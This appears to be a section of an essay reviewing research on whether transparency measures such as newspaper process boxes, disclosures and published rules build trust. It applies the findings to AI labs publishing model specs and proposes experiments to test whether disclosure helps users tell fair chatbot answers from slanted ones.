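Some newspapers have tried adding a box to a story to explain why and how their reporters covered it. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested the idea with stories from USA Today and The Tennessean. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reports that people who saw the box rated the newspaper higher on 11 of 12 qualities, including fairness and lack of bias, regardless of their politics. In one comparison, the average score for "tells the whole story" was 3.4 out of 5 with the box and 2.9 without it, according to News Co/Lab's *UT Austin study suggests process boxes can boost audience trust* (2019). The only quality that did not improve significantly was "does not have an agenda", which is close to what an AI lab wants people to believe about its model.

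The researchers then tried a box in three newspapers owned by McClatchy, and found no significant effect on trust among 321 readers. Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020) reports that 33.7% of readers remembered the box when it was in the middle of the story, and 21.2% when it was at the bottom. Most people who saw the box on its own said it would increase their trust. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect below about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), assuming equal numbers of readers saw each of its three versions.

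Larger and closer tests have given little support to the idea that openness earns trust. *The more, the better?* reports two experiments with 2,262 people, in which transparency did not affect how credible they found newspaper articles. *Designing for Trust* tracked the eye movements of 90 people and found that even paying attention to the box's content did not significantly change how credible they found the article. But Curry and Stroud (2021), in *The effects of journalistic transparency on credibility assessments and engagement intentions*, found a benefit across three news topics. Latvala (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that transparency often has no effect on trust, sometimes a modest positive one, and sometimes a negative one. He adds that such experiments have limitations and may miss long-term effects.

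The Texas researchers also tested a box meant to show balance by directing readers of an article on one side of gun control to an article on the other. In the first experiment, with 791 people, the box made no difference to any of the 12 ratings, and nearly half of those who saw it didn't remember it. In the second, with 442 people, it improved ratings for fairness and for not having an agenda. But the fairness result depended on adjusting for participants' politics and earlier trust in online news, and the researchers did not recommend the box. A chatbot that adds a link to the opposing view may treat its users fairly without convincing them that it does.

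Disclosure can also lower trust because people dislike what they learn. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that readers trusted stories less when they learned that journalists had used AI, and that explaining how humans had checked the work did not make up for this. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found that not every disclosure lowered trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, but giving readers as much detail as they wanted could make them trust the article less. A lab might see a similar reaction if it revealed that another company's model had graded its chatbot's political answers during training. The loss of trust would be justified if users had good reason to dislike the practice.

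### Does it help to know that you could check?

Some editors think published methods reassure even people who never read them. In the Reuters Institute's *These newsrooms are trying to boost trust through transparency. Is it working?*, Sisi Wei of the investigative outlet The Markup says that much of its audience trusts it because they know the methods are there. If the same is true of AI labs, a long published rulebook could earn trust even from people who don't read it. But The Markup's readers may care unusually about methods, and an editor's impression of them is weak evidence.

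*Latent transparency and trust in government* tested the same idea by telling American adults about their right to request government records. Knowing about the right either made no difference to their trust in government agencies or slightly lowered it.

Other research on governments has found similar results. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 publications and found that transparency can increase public participation, improve financial management and reduce corruption, but is less effective at producing trust and legitimacy. *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (Ripamonti, 2024) found that the results depend on the type of study, and that observational studies often link transparency with trust. That could be because openness earns trust too slowly for a short experiment to detect, or because governments that people already trust have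 less to hide.

A lab most wants to persuade the people who distrust it. *Transparency and Trust in Government* describes an experiment in which a high level of transparency made government seem more benevolent to people who knew little about the subject and were inclined to distrust government, but not to people already inclined to trust it. The Reuters Institute found nearly the opposite for news, where transparency mostly deepened the trust of people who already liked journalism. The evidence doesn't show which group a chatbot's critics would resemble.

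### Publishing a rule or explaining a decision

Abiri's evidence that legal form can win legitimacy comes from an experiment in China, but its details are less encouraging for a lab that only publishes a rulebook. In *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked 1,040 urban residents to read about government controls in an invented country, including online censorship and restrictions on street vendors. The stories varied in whether the government issued formal rules, published them, trained the people who enforced them, and guaranteed an explanation to anyone who asked.

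In one story, a streaming platform removes a South Korean series, and a disappointed viewer asks why. Depending on the version, he either hears nothing or learns that the series broke a limit on violent and vulgar content. In every version, he can't watch it and the platform removes the same number of series.

Neither issuing rules nor publishing them had a significant effect on how legitimate the government's actions seemed. Training raised perceived legitimacy by about 0.15 standard deviations, and explanations raised it by about 0.3. In a further survey of 420 people, explanations helped whether or not the government had formal rules.

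Chinese respondents judging a government may not react as American users of a chatbot would. Fu and colleagues doubt that the effect of training would appear in the United States, where earlier research found that the lawfulness of an official's conduct did little for legitimacy. The same research found that fair treatment mattered a great deal, so the result for explanations seems more likely to carry over. A lab might therefore gain more trust by answering people who object to a rule than by publishing the rule. Abiri similarly proposes that decisions with serious consequences come with a short letter giving the reasons in plain language.

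Labs may be tempted to let a chatbot explain its own answers. It can generate a courteous explanation for any of them in seconds, and users might find it as persuasive as a reply from the staff who wrote the rule, even though it would not be a record of why the lab made its choice. In the experiment, explanations made censorship seem more legitimate without restoring anything to the people who had lost access.

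### What chatbot users ask for

General surveys of trust can't show whether openness helps. In a Reuters Institute survey, 40% of people across 47 markets said they trusted most news most of the time. Trusting News cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. With the 85% for Wikipedia, these figures rank the three kinds of publisher in the same order as their openness. But the surveys differed in their questions, respondents and years, and most of the Wikipedia sample read the site several times a week.

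In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) put more specific survey questions to 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy. Only 28% of users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of the policy group. 29% of users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and limitations, compared with 73% of builders.

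Participants rated all 13 kinds of transparency on the list as important, including independent audits and ways to seek redress. When they had to pick the three most useful for an everyday question, they mostly wanted help with judging the answer itself:

| Feature | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Plain-language explanation | 74% |
| Sources | 64% |
| How confident the model is | 48% |
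| System prompt | 17% |
| Ways to seek redress | 8% |
| Independent audit | 6% |

The sample came largely from a paid survey website and the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. None of the scenarios was about a political dispute, where people might care more about who wrote the rules. Users in the focus group did ask who holds AI companies accountable. Even with these limits, a lab that wants ordinary users to benefit from its records should put the relevant part next to the answer. A user who asks about Gaza could see the sources and one sentence on the rule the model is supposed to follow, with a link to the full entry.

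### Trust that people have good reason to give

Most users will never read a model spec, but they can still benefit if somebody competent does. Civio, a Spanish news outlet, publishes its methods although most of its readers never try to repeat the work. The investigative group Bellingcat also publishes its methods, and members of its online community used them to help identify ships involved in an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago. Mowshowitz did ChatGPT's users a similar service by comparing two versions of the Model Spec. People have good reason to trust a publisher if outsiders can find its mistakes and it then corrects them.

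Kittur and colleagues gave readers no good reason for the trust they produced, because they had invented the histories. Real histories would be a better guide to quality, and Towne and colleagues cite later work in which real ones also raised credibility. But a lab, unlike Wikipedia's software, can choose what its log includes. The experiment with talk pages suggests that an honest log full of objections could reduce trust in the lab somewhat, while a bland one might not. A lab that judged its log by how much users trusted the model would have a reason to leave the objections out.

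### An experiment for a lab to run

A better measure is whether openness helps people tell a fair answer from a slanted one. A lab could write answers to contested questions, half of them fair and half deliberately slanted, and check both kinds with paired prompts and raters from each side. It would then show some volunteers only the answer, and others the answer along with the rule, the main objection to it and the model's latest test results. In this invented example, the volunteers rate their trust in the answer from 1 to 7.

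| What volunteers see | Trust in fair answers | Trust in slanted answers | Gap | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.30 |
| With record A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4.80 |
| With record B | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 4.25 |

Record B is the one to publish. It slightly lowers average trust but nearly triples the gap in trust between the slanted answers and the others. Record A raises trust in all the answers, including the slanted ones, so a lab that looked only at the average would choose it.

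A third group should see an empty assurance, such as a badge with the words "rigorous neutrality process" next to the answer. If the badge raises trust as much as a real record does, people are responding to the appearance of procedure rather than its content. A fourth group should be able to object and get a reply from staff, because explanations had the largest effect in the Chinese experiment.

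The lab should report the results separately for people whose side the slant favours. People on the other side will often notice the slant without help, so the harder test is whether a record makes people suspicious of an answer they like. The lab should also track what people do, such as whether they open a source or come back the following month, because participants in the earlier studies misjudged how disclosure affected them.

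The experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups (fair or slanted answers, with or without the record) to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.15 standard deviations in the gap, at the usual 5% threshold. That is 5,600 people for each record, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily recruit. The company would have to get their consent to seeing some misleading answers, tell them afterwards which ones it had slanted, and avoid questions about a coming election.

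A separate trial could measure whether openness helps experts find faults. The lab would plant several faults in a test version of its model, such as an unapproved line in the system prompt or a one-sided instruction to raters. It would give one group of journalists and researchers only the chatbot and another group both the chatbot and the full log, then count the faults each group found in a week. If the second group found many more, the log would be worth keeping even if it did not increase ordinary users' trust in the model.
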